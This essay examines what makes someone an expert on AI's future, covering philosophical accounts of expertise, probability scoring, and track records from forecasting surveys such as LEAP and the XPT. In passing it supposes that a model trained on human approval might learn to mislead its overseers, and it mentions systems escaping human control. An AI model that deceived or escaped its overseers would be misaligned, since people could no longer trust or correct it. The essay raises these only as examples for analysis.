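# What makes someone an expert on the future of AI

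## What an expert is, and what people ask experts about AI

An expert is someone unusually competent in a subject or task, whom other people rely on for answers or for work they could not do themselves. Courts hear from forensic scientists, patients consult specialists, and governments appoint scientific advisers. Journalists, legislators and investors now ask experts about artificial intelligence (AI) too. Many of their questions are about systems that nobody has built yet, including what these systems will be able to do, when they will arrive, and how dangerous they will be.

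Philosophers have no widely accepted definition of an expert, according to *Experts*, a survey of the philosophical literature by Eder and Brössel. Eder and Brössel don't propose one themselves, because different experts are good at different cognitive tasks. They cite the philosopher Oliver Scholz, who thinks we should look for symptoms of expertise instead of trying to define it. Philosophers who do offer definitions disagree about whether the defining feature is true beliefs, practised skill, or the help that experts give to laypeople or to research.

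### What expertise is, how to recognise it, what authority it confers

In the chapter *Experts*, Grundmann separates three questions: what an expert is, how laypeople can identify one, and how much weight they should give to what an expert tells them.

A patient who cannot check a cardiologist's reasoning can still look for evidence of expertise in the cardiologist's degrees, publications, standing among colleagues and past results. Watson's short introduction to the topic, *Expertise*, lists similar indicators and warns that they are imperfect, since some degrees and awards mean little and some fields have no track record to consult. Eder and Brössel rate track record and skill in argument as the strongest signs, but mainly for other experts to use. A layperson can tell whether last week's weather forecast was right but usually cannot tell whether a claim in particle physics is right.

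Once a layperson has found an expert, the next question is how much weight to give the expert's judgment. Grundmann holds that treating someone as an authority means deferring to their judgments within the domain, whatever one's own reasons for thinking otherwise. Grundmann concedes that this is controversial. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey holds that experts are advisers, whose word is strong evidence for the layperson to weigh along with the rest. Neither view gives experts a right to decide for other people. Watson calls the authority of experts epistemic, meaning that it gives others good reason to believe them, and contrasts it with political authority, the power to make decisions and enforce them.

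The main subject here is what expertise consists of, because nobody can say whether a doctorate is a good sign of expertise without some idea of what it is. The questions of how to identify experts and what authority they have come up where they bear on that subject.

### Judging well and doing something well

Grundmann, following the philosopher Alvin Goldman, divides experts into two kinds. Performative experts are very competent at doing things, such as building tables, playing chess or scoring goals. Cognitive experts are competent at making judgments. *Expertise: An Interdisciplinary Solution* traces this division back at least to Plato's *Statesman*.

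Definitions of cognitive expertise vary in wording, and the wording affects who counts as an expert. *What is an expert?*, an article on the same distinction, calls it "epistemic expertise" and defines it as the capacity to provide strong justifications for a range of propositions in a domain. A forecaster who is nearly always right about elections and can never say why would not meet this definition, but would seem to meet one that requires only competent judgment.

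Sources also disagree somewhat about how separate the two sorts are. *What is an expert?* treats them as conceptually and logically distinct, while Eder and Brössel agree with Goldman that no strict line divides them. Both may be right, since two concepts can differ even if most real work calls on both. A radiologist reading an X-ray, one of Watson's examples, uses a trained eye and arrives at a judgment. In AI, an engineer who can reliably train very large models is a performative expert. Someone who can tell which of two explanations of a model's errors is correct is a cognitive expert, and the same person may be both. Claims about the future of AI are judgments, so the expertise that matters for them is cognitive.

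Being an expert is also different from having a reputation as one. Grundmann points out that a scientific genius may go unrecognised, and that a charlatan may be known for competence he lacks. Eder and Brössel observe that if reputation made someone an expert, calling a successful charlatan a fake would seem self-contradictory. Watson adds a more troubling case, a field that contains no knowledge or well-justified belief and therefore has no experts, however many people claim the title. This could be true of some questions about future AI.

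### Why expertise is relative to a domain

A domain is the set of questions or tasks in which someone is or is not an expert. It can be as wide as a discipline or as narrow as a single surgical procedure. Eder and Brössel explain that expertise must be restricted to a domain because what counts as an achievement differs between domains, so a person's standing in one tells us little about their standing in another. They also make expertise relative to time, because people gain and lose abilities. Watson says one reason the public distrusts experts is that they overreach, as when physicists offer political commentary.

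"AI" is too broad to be a useful domain in this sense. Questions about AI include how to make a model learn from less data and how quickly hospitals will change their routines to use AI, but different people have spent their careers on each. Whether someone is "an AI expert" therefore depends on which question is meant.

In public debate, people call at least six groups experts on the future of AI. AI researchers design and train the systems. Safety researchers study how those systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. Company leaders decide what to build and see results before outsiders do, but they also have a financial interest in what the public believes. Superforecasters were selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Economists estimate effects on growth and employment, and philosophers study what is valuable, what has a mind,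 and whether conclusions follow from their premises.

Survey organisers have to decide who counts as an expert. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first report of a repeated survey known as LEAP, counts computer scientists, economists and technologists as experts and treats superforecasters as a separate group. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, or XPT, also distinguished superforecasters from subject specialists among its 169 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute ran both projects.

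Individuals often cross these boundaries. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and also publishes forecasts. In November 2026 METR released *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read the study as evidence that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate. Cotra added that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Cotra had not worked on the study or seen the full version. The assessors disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, and that even the people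 at METR and Anthropic who had seen it were significantly uncertain about how to interpret it.

### What AI systems can do in late 2026

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof by working with Anthropic's language model Claude, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified all 17 million lines of the computer-checked proof as correct. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The best models do worse where success is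 hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

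### Probability forecasts and reference classes

Experts on the future often answer with a probability forecast, a number between 0 and 1 (or a percentage) for how likely a stated event is to happen by a stated date. A forecaster who gives an event a 70 percent chance expects it to happen, but also expects to be wrong on about three in ten such forecasts. A single outcome is therefore little evidence of how good the forecaster is. A better test is whether about 70 percent of all the events the forecaster gave a 70 percent chance happened.

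For example, experts in LEAP's 2025 report gave a 60 percent chance that AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these seven mathematical problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize, as Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. So the event happened about fourteen years before the deadline. Someone who had said 95 percent did better on this question than someone who had said 60, but a 60 percent forecast always allowed for an early success, and it would take many more questions to tell who is the better forecaster.

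Forecasters often estimate a probability by starting from a reference class, a set of past cases they consider similar enough to the new one. If 30 of 100 comparable railway projects opened on time, a forecaster might start at 30 percent for the next project and then adjust for how it differs from the others. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which past cases are comparable.

This difficulty is severe for AI. In a survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, LEAP panelists placed AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale of technologies. Experts gave, on average, a 35 percent chance that its impact would be at the level of electricity, 24 percent at that of agriculture and 11 percent at that of the rise of humans. A forecaster who classes AI with electricity can study other modern inventions and records of how fast factories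 and households adopted them, while one who classes it with the rise of humans has only that one case. A forecaster can't determine from the past cases alone which grouping is right.

### Five kinds of question about the future of AI

Questions about the future of AI differ in what it takes to answer them, so a person could be an expert on one kind but not another.

The most tractable kind of question asks for *a measurable result in the near future*, so forecasters soon find out how good their answers were. METR measures tasks by how long they take a human specialist. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP panelists for the longest task that any model would complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Experts gave a median of 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. Three days before the survey closed,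 METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

*The date of a milestone* is harder to pin down, partly because the milestone must first be defined. In the same survey, artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts forecast whether and when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave this an 80 percent chance of happening before 2100 and, if it happened, a 50 percent chance of happening by 2050.

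The 2050 date rests on a supposition to which the median expert gave an 80 percent probability. On that supposition, the median expert gave AGI a 50 percent chance by 2050 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. A person who held all these median views would put the overall probability at 40 percent by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60 percent by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75), and would reach even odds somewhere between the two dates. Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year was published six months after this survey. It will be clear by the end of 2027 whether the extrapolation held, but the panel's dates could stay untested for decades.

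*A conditional claim* is about what would happen if something else happened. Safety researchers make many such claims about how a system would behave if it were trained in a certain way. For example, a researcher might claim that if people train a model by rewarding the answers they like, and the model comes to know much more than they do, it will learn to mislead them. The researcher can believe this without believing that anyone will build such a model. The claim can't be tested directly unless someone does, and even then people could disagree about whether the training matched the description. Experiments on existing models are relevant only to the extent that later models resemble them.

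"Will AI cause a catastrophe?" is *a composite question*, one whose answer depends on several sub-questions that belong to different fields. It turns on how capable the systems become, on whether they or their users attempt serious harm, on how well power grids and hospitals hold up, and on what governments do in the meantime. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives LEAP's answers from May and June 2026, with catastrophe defined as an AI-related event in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end:

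| Pace of AI progress up to 2030 | Median expert, by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute says rapid progress raises the risk roughly fivefold. That fits the two later dates, but the medians for 2030 differ by a factor of more than twelve. The estimates depend on how the event is defined at least as much as on the pace of progress. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. In their written reasons, panelists disagreed about whether smaller warning events would prompt protective laws before anything reached the 10 percent threshold. This is a political question, and skill in training neural networks does not obviously help answer it.

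Even people who all accepted the figure of 5 percent by 2050 under rapid progress could disagree about whether the benefits of rapid progress would justify such a risk, and about who is entitled to impose it on everyone else. What risk is acceptable is *a question of value*, though it can sound much like a factual question. The same panel gave even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. By the end of that year anyone will be able to look up whether one of them did, but no one can look up whether they should. Watson leaves open whether ethics, justice and politics have experts at all.

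## Expertise as having more true beliefs than most people

Someone who asks an expert when AGI will arrive wants the right date. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, Goldman (2001) based a definition of cognitive expertise on this wish, proposing that experts on a domain have more true beliefs about it than the vast majority of people do, "and/or" fewer false ones. Philosophers call this a truth-linked, or veritistic, account.

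In 2018 Goldman revised the definition and offered two versions:

- TL1: Someone is an expert on a domain if and only if that person has more true beliefs about it, and fewer false ones, than most people.
- TL2: Someone is an expert on a domain if and only if that person meets the condition in TL1 and also has a very substantial number of true beliefs about the domain.

TL1 is purely comparative, so how much an expert must know depends on how much other people know. TL2 adds an absolute threshold. Goldman justifies the threshold with the example of an astronomer who has just discovered a planet in a distant galaxy and has three true beliefs about it. Nobody else has any, but three truths seem too few to make anyone an expert on a planet. Goldman doesn't say where the threshold lies, arguing that "expert" is a vague word and its definition can be equally vague.

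Both versions depend on who "most people" are. The best physician of the eighth century held many more false medical beliefs than an average physician does today. Goldman thinks we can still call this physician an expert because we compare him only with others of his time. The comparison group matters for AI too. A graduate student who has trained a few small language models knows more about language models than nearly everyone alive, but less than most of the people who build them for a living.

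Fileva, in *What Do Experts Know?*, objects that anyone who has taken a college chemistry class probably knows more chemistry than most people, but most of these students are not experts. Fileva considers requiring experts to be in the 99.99th percentile. But even a very high rank may not be enough, because when nobody knows much about a question, a person can rank first while knowing very little. Democritus may have had more true beliefs about matter than any of his contemporaries, but Fileva doubts that this made him an expert on what matter is made of.

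### The trouble with counting false beliefs

In *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, Croce argues, as the philosophers Oliver Scholz and David Coady had before, that Goldman should drop the clause about false beliefs. Goldman's 2001 wording allowed someone to qualify just by having fewer false beliefs than most people. People with no interest in a subject can do that, since they rarely form beliefs about it. So can a local sceptic, who suspends judgment on a particular subject because they think knowledge of it is impossible. Croce imagines a herbalist with no opinions about an experimental cancer drug. The herbalist has fewer false beliefs about the drug than the oncologists testing it, but a patient who wanted to know its side effects should ask the oncologists.

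TL1 excludes the herbalist because it also requires more true beliefs. Croce objects that TL1 excludes too many people. Researchers who work on hard questions form many beliefs and test new theories, so they may well have more false beliefs than people who never think about the subject. Even Goldman's astronomer fails TL1 if we read it strictly, since people who have never heard of the planet have no false beliefs about it. Goldman noticed this and suggested in a footnote that experts might only need a high ratio of true beliefs to false ones.

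Counting only true beliefs doesn't work either. Grundmann points out that a gullible person who accepts nearly everything may form more true beliefs than a careful person who rejects some true claims along with the false ones. Grundmann therefore looks for both the ability to form many beliefs about the domain and reliability in forming them.

### A hundred propositions about AI

An invented example shows how much the wording matters. Suppose that in 2026 people consider 100 yes-or-no propositions about what AI will be like in 2035, and that in 2035 everyone can see which were true. A bold forecaster takes a side on all 100 and is right about 60. A cautious forecaster takes a side on only 30 and is right about 27. An agnostic thinks the future of AI is unknowable and takes no sides. Nearly everyone else takes a side on 40 and is right about 20. In this example, the threshold for TL2 is 50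 true beliefs.

| Condition for being an expert | Bold (60 true, 40 false) | Cautious (27 true, 3 false) | Agnostic (0 true, 0 false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More true *or* fewer false than most | Expert | Expert | Expert |
| More true *and* fewer false than most (TL1) | Not an expert | Expert | Not an expert |
| TL1 plus at least 50 true (TL2) | Not an expert | Not an expert | Not an expert |
| More true than most | Expert | Expert | Not an expert |

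The bold forecaster has the most true beliefs, but the cautious forecaster has a higher share of beliefs that are true, at 90 percent compared with 60. The agnostic has no beliefs from which to calculate a share. Which forecaster is more useful depends on what a person wants to know, since the cautious one is the better source on the 30 propositions they have beliefs about but can't help with the other 70.

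The totals also depend on how someone chose the propositions. If 40 of the 100 were versions of the claim that AI progress would continue at its 2026 pace, a person who was right about the pace would gain 40 true beliefs from one insight or one lucky guess. Goldman concedes that some propositions matter more than others for understanding a domain, and that there is no easy way to spell out which. Eder and Brössel doubt more generally that anyone can measure how much of a domain a person knows.

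### Whether experts need to pass a threshold

Coady rejects the threshold and defines an expert simply as someone with a significantly greater store of accurate information about a subject than most people (quoted in Alexandra's 2014 review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now*). According to Croce, Coady thinks such people are experts in their community whether or not they are well informed from a "God's-eye point of view".

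Croce illustrates this with Emma, who belongs to a closed community led by a faith healer and has read an introductory medical textbook. She falls far below any reasonable threshold for expertise in medicine, but the other members would do much better to ask her than the healer. Croce agrees that Emma is an expert if the purpose of experts is to help laypeople, but rejects that view of their purpose.

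Grundmann defends the threshold by asking whether laypeople should defer to such a person. Suppose most people are right about 10 of the 100 propositions, while one woman is right about 20. She comfortably meets TL1, but anyone who believed the opposite of each of her answers would be right about 80. Something like this could happen with AI if nearly everyone shared a mistaken assumption. For example, if most people greatly underestimated how fast AI would improve, someone who underestimated it slightly less would be more accurate than most but still badly wrong.

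If expertise requires a fixed threshold of true beliefs, Copernicus and Newton may never have been experts. Watson, in The Brains Blog's *Expertise and Cognition*, notes that physicists now think a substantial portion of what Copernicus and Newton believed was false. The truths of physics have not changed since then, so if their beliefs would miss the threshold today, they missed it then too, and we can't say that they were experts in their own time but would not be now. Ferreira Filho, in *Outlines for a Metatheory of Expertise from the Veritistic Approach*, quotes Watson's further argument that if physicists in two hundred years show that today's physicists are wrong, then today's physicists are not experts either.

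Eder and Brössel report that Watson suggests letting the threshold vary with time. Grundmann compares experts with other people of their own time but still requires sufficient competence. On his view, the ancient astronomer Ptolemy was an expert in his day, but Franz Gall, who claimed to read personality from the shape of the skull, never was, because nobody can competently judge personality that way.

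Ptolemy's case is easier to accept if we divide the domain. He was wrong that the sun and planets revolve around the Earth, but his model predicted the positions of the planets fairly well. Similarly, someone might have enough true beliefs to pass a reasonable threshold on how next year's AI models will perform in standard tests, but far too few on why they perform that way or how they will affect the economy.

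### Degrees of belief

A probability forecast is not always a belief. When LEAP's experts gave a 60 percent chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, they did not quite believe it would, but they had not suspended judgment either. Goldman also counts high degrees of belief, but 60 percent is not a high degree.

A fuller version of this definition would score every probability by its distance from the truth. The Brier score does this by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An expert would then be someone whose average score is lower than most people's and below some fixed limit.

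Return to the 100 propositions, and suppose that everyone put 90 percent on each side they took and 50 percent on each question they left open. Each correct answer at 90 percent then scores 0.01, each wrong one 0.81 and each open question 0.25. The averages are:

| Person | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Cautious forecaster | 0.20 |
| Agnostic | 0.25 |
| Nearly everyone else | 0.31 |
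| Bold forecaster | 0.33 |

The bold forecaster had the most true beliefs but now comes last because of overconfidence. If the forecaster had held the same opinions with 60 percent confidence instead of 90, the score would have been 0.24, narrowly beating the agnostic.

The agnostic also beats most people here without knowing anything about AI. This is the problem of the local sceptic again, but requiring more true beliefs can't solve it this time, because a single score has replaced the two counts. A threshold can solve it by requiring an expert to do at least better than 0.25, the score anyone can get by answering 50 percent to every question. This is a good reason to keep some threshold, even if Coady is right that we often call people experts without applying one.

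### Lucky guesses, borrowed answers and evidence

A person can also have true beliefs by luck. If a million people each answered twenty yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, on average about one would get all twenty right. Goldman observed in 2001 that lucky guesses are much less likely when a question has very many possible answers, such as which series of steps will land a spaceship on the moon. Many questions about AI, including whether it will cause a catastrophe, have only two possible answers.

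Other people get their true beliefs honestly but have little skill of their own. Croce describes Denny, a ski instructor who memorises the answers to 10,000 physiology questions so that his brother can cheat in an exam. Denny has more true beliefs about physiology than most people, and probably enough to meet a threshold for expertise, but he doesn't understand how they fit together. Croce concludes that experts need better understanding than most people, where understanding means grasping how the parts of a subject are connected.

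Goldman's 2001 account could also exclude Denny because it required experts to be able to find true answers to new questions, and Denny could not answer a 10,001st. Grundmann's example of Max is harder for this account to exclude. Max knows no advanced mathematics, but his friend Andrew, a famous mathematician, instantly answers anything Max asks. Max can therefore find true answers to new questions without being a mathematician. The equivalent in AI would be a commentator whose accurate predictions all came from a friend at a leading company.

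Grundmann does not think that expertise also requires understanding. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan found correct solutions to hard problems without having proofs of them, and Grundmann concludes that Ramanujan was an expert who lacked understanding. Eder and Brössel reply that Ramanujan's insight looks like a prime example of understanding.

Another way to deal with luck is to define experts by their evidence. Goldman sets out two such definitions:

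- E1: Someone is an expert on a domain if and only if that person has substantially more evidence about it, or better evidence, than most people in the relevant comparison class.
- E2: Someone is an expert on a domain if and only if that person has more or better evidence about it than most people in the comparison class, and regularly matches their degrees of belief to all the evidence they have.

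E1 excludes lucky guessers, who have no more evidence than anyone else. E2 also excludes people who have plenty of evidence but ignore it. Neither requires anyone to know what the truth is.

Goldman still prefers truth, for two reasons. People consult experts to learn true answers, which only makes sense if experts are reasonably likely to have them. People also disagree about how to weigh evidence, so a belief could be justified under one set of rules and unjustified under another, and whether the person holding it was an expert would depend on the rules. Goldman mentions two possible replies to the second reason, that only one set of rules is correct or that reasonable sets agree often enough to leave plenty of clear cases.

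The second reply is weaker for AI than for most subjects, because people disagree about rules of this kind. Some treat a theoretical argument about what goals a very capable system would pursue as serious evidence about the risk of catastrophe, while others give weight only to experiments on existing models. The two groups could read all the same papers and still disagree about which of them had the better evidence.

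### Experts whom nobody can yet identify

Watson's first objection to accounts that tie expertise to truth is that nobody may be able to tell who has the true beliefs. Goldman accepts that we may not learn whether someone was an expert until decades or even centuries after their death, and answers that "such is life". Something can be a fact even if it is hard to discover. Goldman says mainstream epistemologists assume that what makes a proposition true generally doesn't depend on what any person or community thinks.

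This defence of the definition seems right. A well can be poisonous before anyone has a way to test the water, and a definition of "poisonous" that depended on the available tests would be bad. The definition of expertise is also useful before anyone can apply it fully. It explains why a doctorate or a good reputation matters, as a sign that the person is likely to be right, and why neither is enough. It also gives people who disagree about AI a reason to write down now which propositions they believe, so that someone can check them later.

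But Goldman's reply leaves more unsettled for AI than for medicine. Doctors can already check many of each other's beliefs, so waiting a long time to check the rest does little harm. Nearly all the important propositions about whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 are still open, and by the time they are settled it will be too late to ask for advice. Some definitions of expertise add understanding and independent judgment to true belief, but Fileva points out that laypeople mostly can't tell who meets those conditions either. Giving up on truth would therefore not by itself make experts easy to find.

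Defining expertise by true beliefs also raises the question of whether claims about the future are true or false yet. Goldman gives the example of a statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could not tell whether it was true, but people in Santa Fe on that day will be able to tell by looking up. Goldman calls the statement timeless and thinks an astronomer can know its truth long beforehand. The movements of the sun, earth and moon already determine whether there will be an eclipse, but the arrival of AGI depends partly on decisions that companies and governments have not yet made. Some philosophers, drawing on Aristotle's discussion of whether there will be a sea battle tomorrow, hold that statements about undecided events are neither true nor false until those events are decided.

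If they are right, nobody in 2026 has any true beliefs about when AGI will arrive, so by TL1 and TL2 nobody is an expert on it. We could instead judge people afterwards, by comparing what they believed in 2026 with what had happened by 2050. That works whichever view of truth is correct, but it would only let us say in 2050 that someone had been right, not in 2026 that they are an expert. It also fails for conditional claims whose conditions are never met, since no outcome will show who was right.

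One advantage of the evidence-based definitions is that we can apply them now. The METR staff who saw the evidence Anthropic redacted from the published assessment have more evidence than almost anyone about whether AI is speeding up the company's research. By E1, they are experts on that question whatever the truth turns out to be. By E2, they are experts if they also match their confidence to the evidence, and the uncertainty they admitted may be a sign that they do.

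However, people can qualify as experts too easily under E1 and E2. Neither has a threshold, so someone could qualify with slightly relevant evidence if everyone else has none. A researcher who has run hundreds of experiments on current models has far more evidence about AI in 2100 than most people, but that evidence may still be weak.

Grundmann's own definition deals with this by adding conditions. An expert must have more evidence than the majority, reason better from it, and be sufficiently competent on that basis. Competence here means forming many beliefs reliably, so the last condition still depends on having true beliefs. Applying the definition to forecasts for 2100 would require knowing whether good reasoning from today's evidence reliably leads to true beliefs about AI that far ahead, and nobody knows that yet.

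Goldman's 2001 paper also allows for a weaker sense of "expert". It distinguishes the primary questions of a domain from secondary questions about what the evidence is and what prominent researchers think of it. For AI, a primary question is whether advanced systems will escape human control, and a secondary one is what researchers have found when testing existing systems for signs of this. Many people have true beliefs about the secondary questions, and anyone with enough time can check those beliefs now. These people can be experts in the weaker sense even if they turn out to be largely wrong about the primary questions.

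## Whether the reliability of AI forecasters can be measured

If experts have to be reliable, one way to test whether someone is an expert on the future of AI is to check how their earlier forecasts turned out. Since 2022, researchers have collected enough forecasts about AI to start doing this. So far they can only check forecasts of the next few years, and it is not obvious what the results show about forecasts for 2100.

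### How to score a probability

Besides the Brier score, researchers often use the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Dropping the minus sign turns it into a penalty, so that lower is better, as with the Brier score.

Suppose one forecaster gives a 70 percent chance that a new model will pass a particular test this year, another gives 95 percent, and a third is certain it will.

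| Forecast | Brier score if it passes | Brier score if it fails | Logarithmic penalty if it passes | Logarithmic penalty if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | Infinite |

Both scores are *proper*, which means that forecasters can expect to score best by stating the probability they believe. If the true chance of passing is 70 percent, a forecaster who says 70 will average a Brier score of 0.21 over many such questions (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49), and one who says 95 will average 0.27. Their average logarithmic penalties will be 0.61 and 0.93. However, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* warns that large prizes for the top few forecasters can tempt people to report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

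The two scores differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. If one person gives a disaster a 1 percent chance, another gives it one in a million, and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.98 and almost exactly 1, but their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 13.8. If the disaster does not happen, neither score separates them by much, since the person who said 1 percent is worse off by only 0.0001 on the Brier score and 0.01 on the logarithmic one.

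### What forecasters got right and wrong after 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT from June to October 2022, rewarding participants for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Participants answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. By mid-2025 the institute knew the outcomes of 38, which it summarised in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

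Four of the outcomes were AI results. Three were scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The other was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
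|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. Multiplying the ratios between the columns would favour the domain experts by about 65 to 1, but this is valid only if the four results are independent. All four depended on how fast language models improved, so someone who misjudged that would have been wrong on all of them. The evidence therefore favours the domain experts by much less, perhaps by not much more than the 4 to 1 that the Olympiad result gives by itself.

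Forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, when the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median domain expert 600,000. The domain experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

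Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants scored only 0.18 standard deviations better than the least accurate, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the gap between the 50th percentile and the 3rd.

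However, individual participants did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend formula.

The participants were experts on these questions by Goldman's standard, which compares them with most people. They would not meet a standard of beating a line drawn through past data. That standard may be unfair to them, because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and formulas do well on those. People usually consult an expert because they suspect that a trend is about to break, and the 38 questions included few such breaks.

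### A survey of people who expected fast progress

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts for 2025 from a different group with different views. It recruited 421 people, mostly through social media and its newsletter. According to Epoch AI, most had some experience in AI, but usually no more than five years. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

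| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
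| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Of the forecasts for the other three tests, one was too high and two were too low. This looks much better than the XPT's record on AI, but the forecasters were looking only a year ahead, and some of them knew that OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the FrontierMath score to 24 percent and the SWE-Bench score to 71.7 percent.

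They did worse on effects outside the laboratory. Revenue was nearly twice what they expected, and public concern was less than a third. They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were, giving 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for the ability to act autonomously and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score of these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the score for answering 50 percent every time. Three questions are far too few to show that the forecasters lacked skill, but they do show that accuracy on tests need not carry over to judgments about risk.

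Epoch AI also compared people who expected human-level machines by 2030 with people who expected them later. The second group did slightly better on the survey, but the difference was not statistically significant. One year's results therefore could not show which group was right about the longer term.

### The Millennium Prize forecasts

LEAP should eventually provide a longer record. The institute launched it in June 2025 and in November reported on a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. Panelists answer monthly surveys, which took the median expert 44 minutes, and write down their reasons. The institute will score forecasts against public data where it can, and otherwise against the panel's own best estimate of the true value on the date in question. It will never score the question of whether AI's impact will resemble that of electricity or agriculture, because it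 considers the answer inherently subjective.

In its second LEAP survey, from 18 August to 15 September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the answers of 277 experts. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also worked on LEAP, explained his own answer in the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

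| By the end of | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Mayland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3–20% | 2% |
| 2030 | 20% | 10–50% | 40% |
| 2040 | 60% | 30–81% | 80% |

AI solved two of the problems within 15 months of the survey. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours (Daily Baltic, *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed*, 2026). Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. A week before that proof, forecasters still expected the hypothesis to remain unsolved until 2035, according to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in the blogger Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

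The official answer to the 2027 question may still be "no". Under LEAP's criteria, the answer is "yes" only if the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, credibly reports by the deadline that AI has found a solution or that people have found one with substantial help from AI. If people found it with AI's help, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that AI's contribution was original and important, and that people probably could not have made it without AI.

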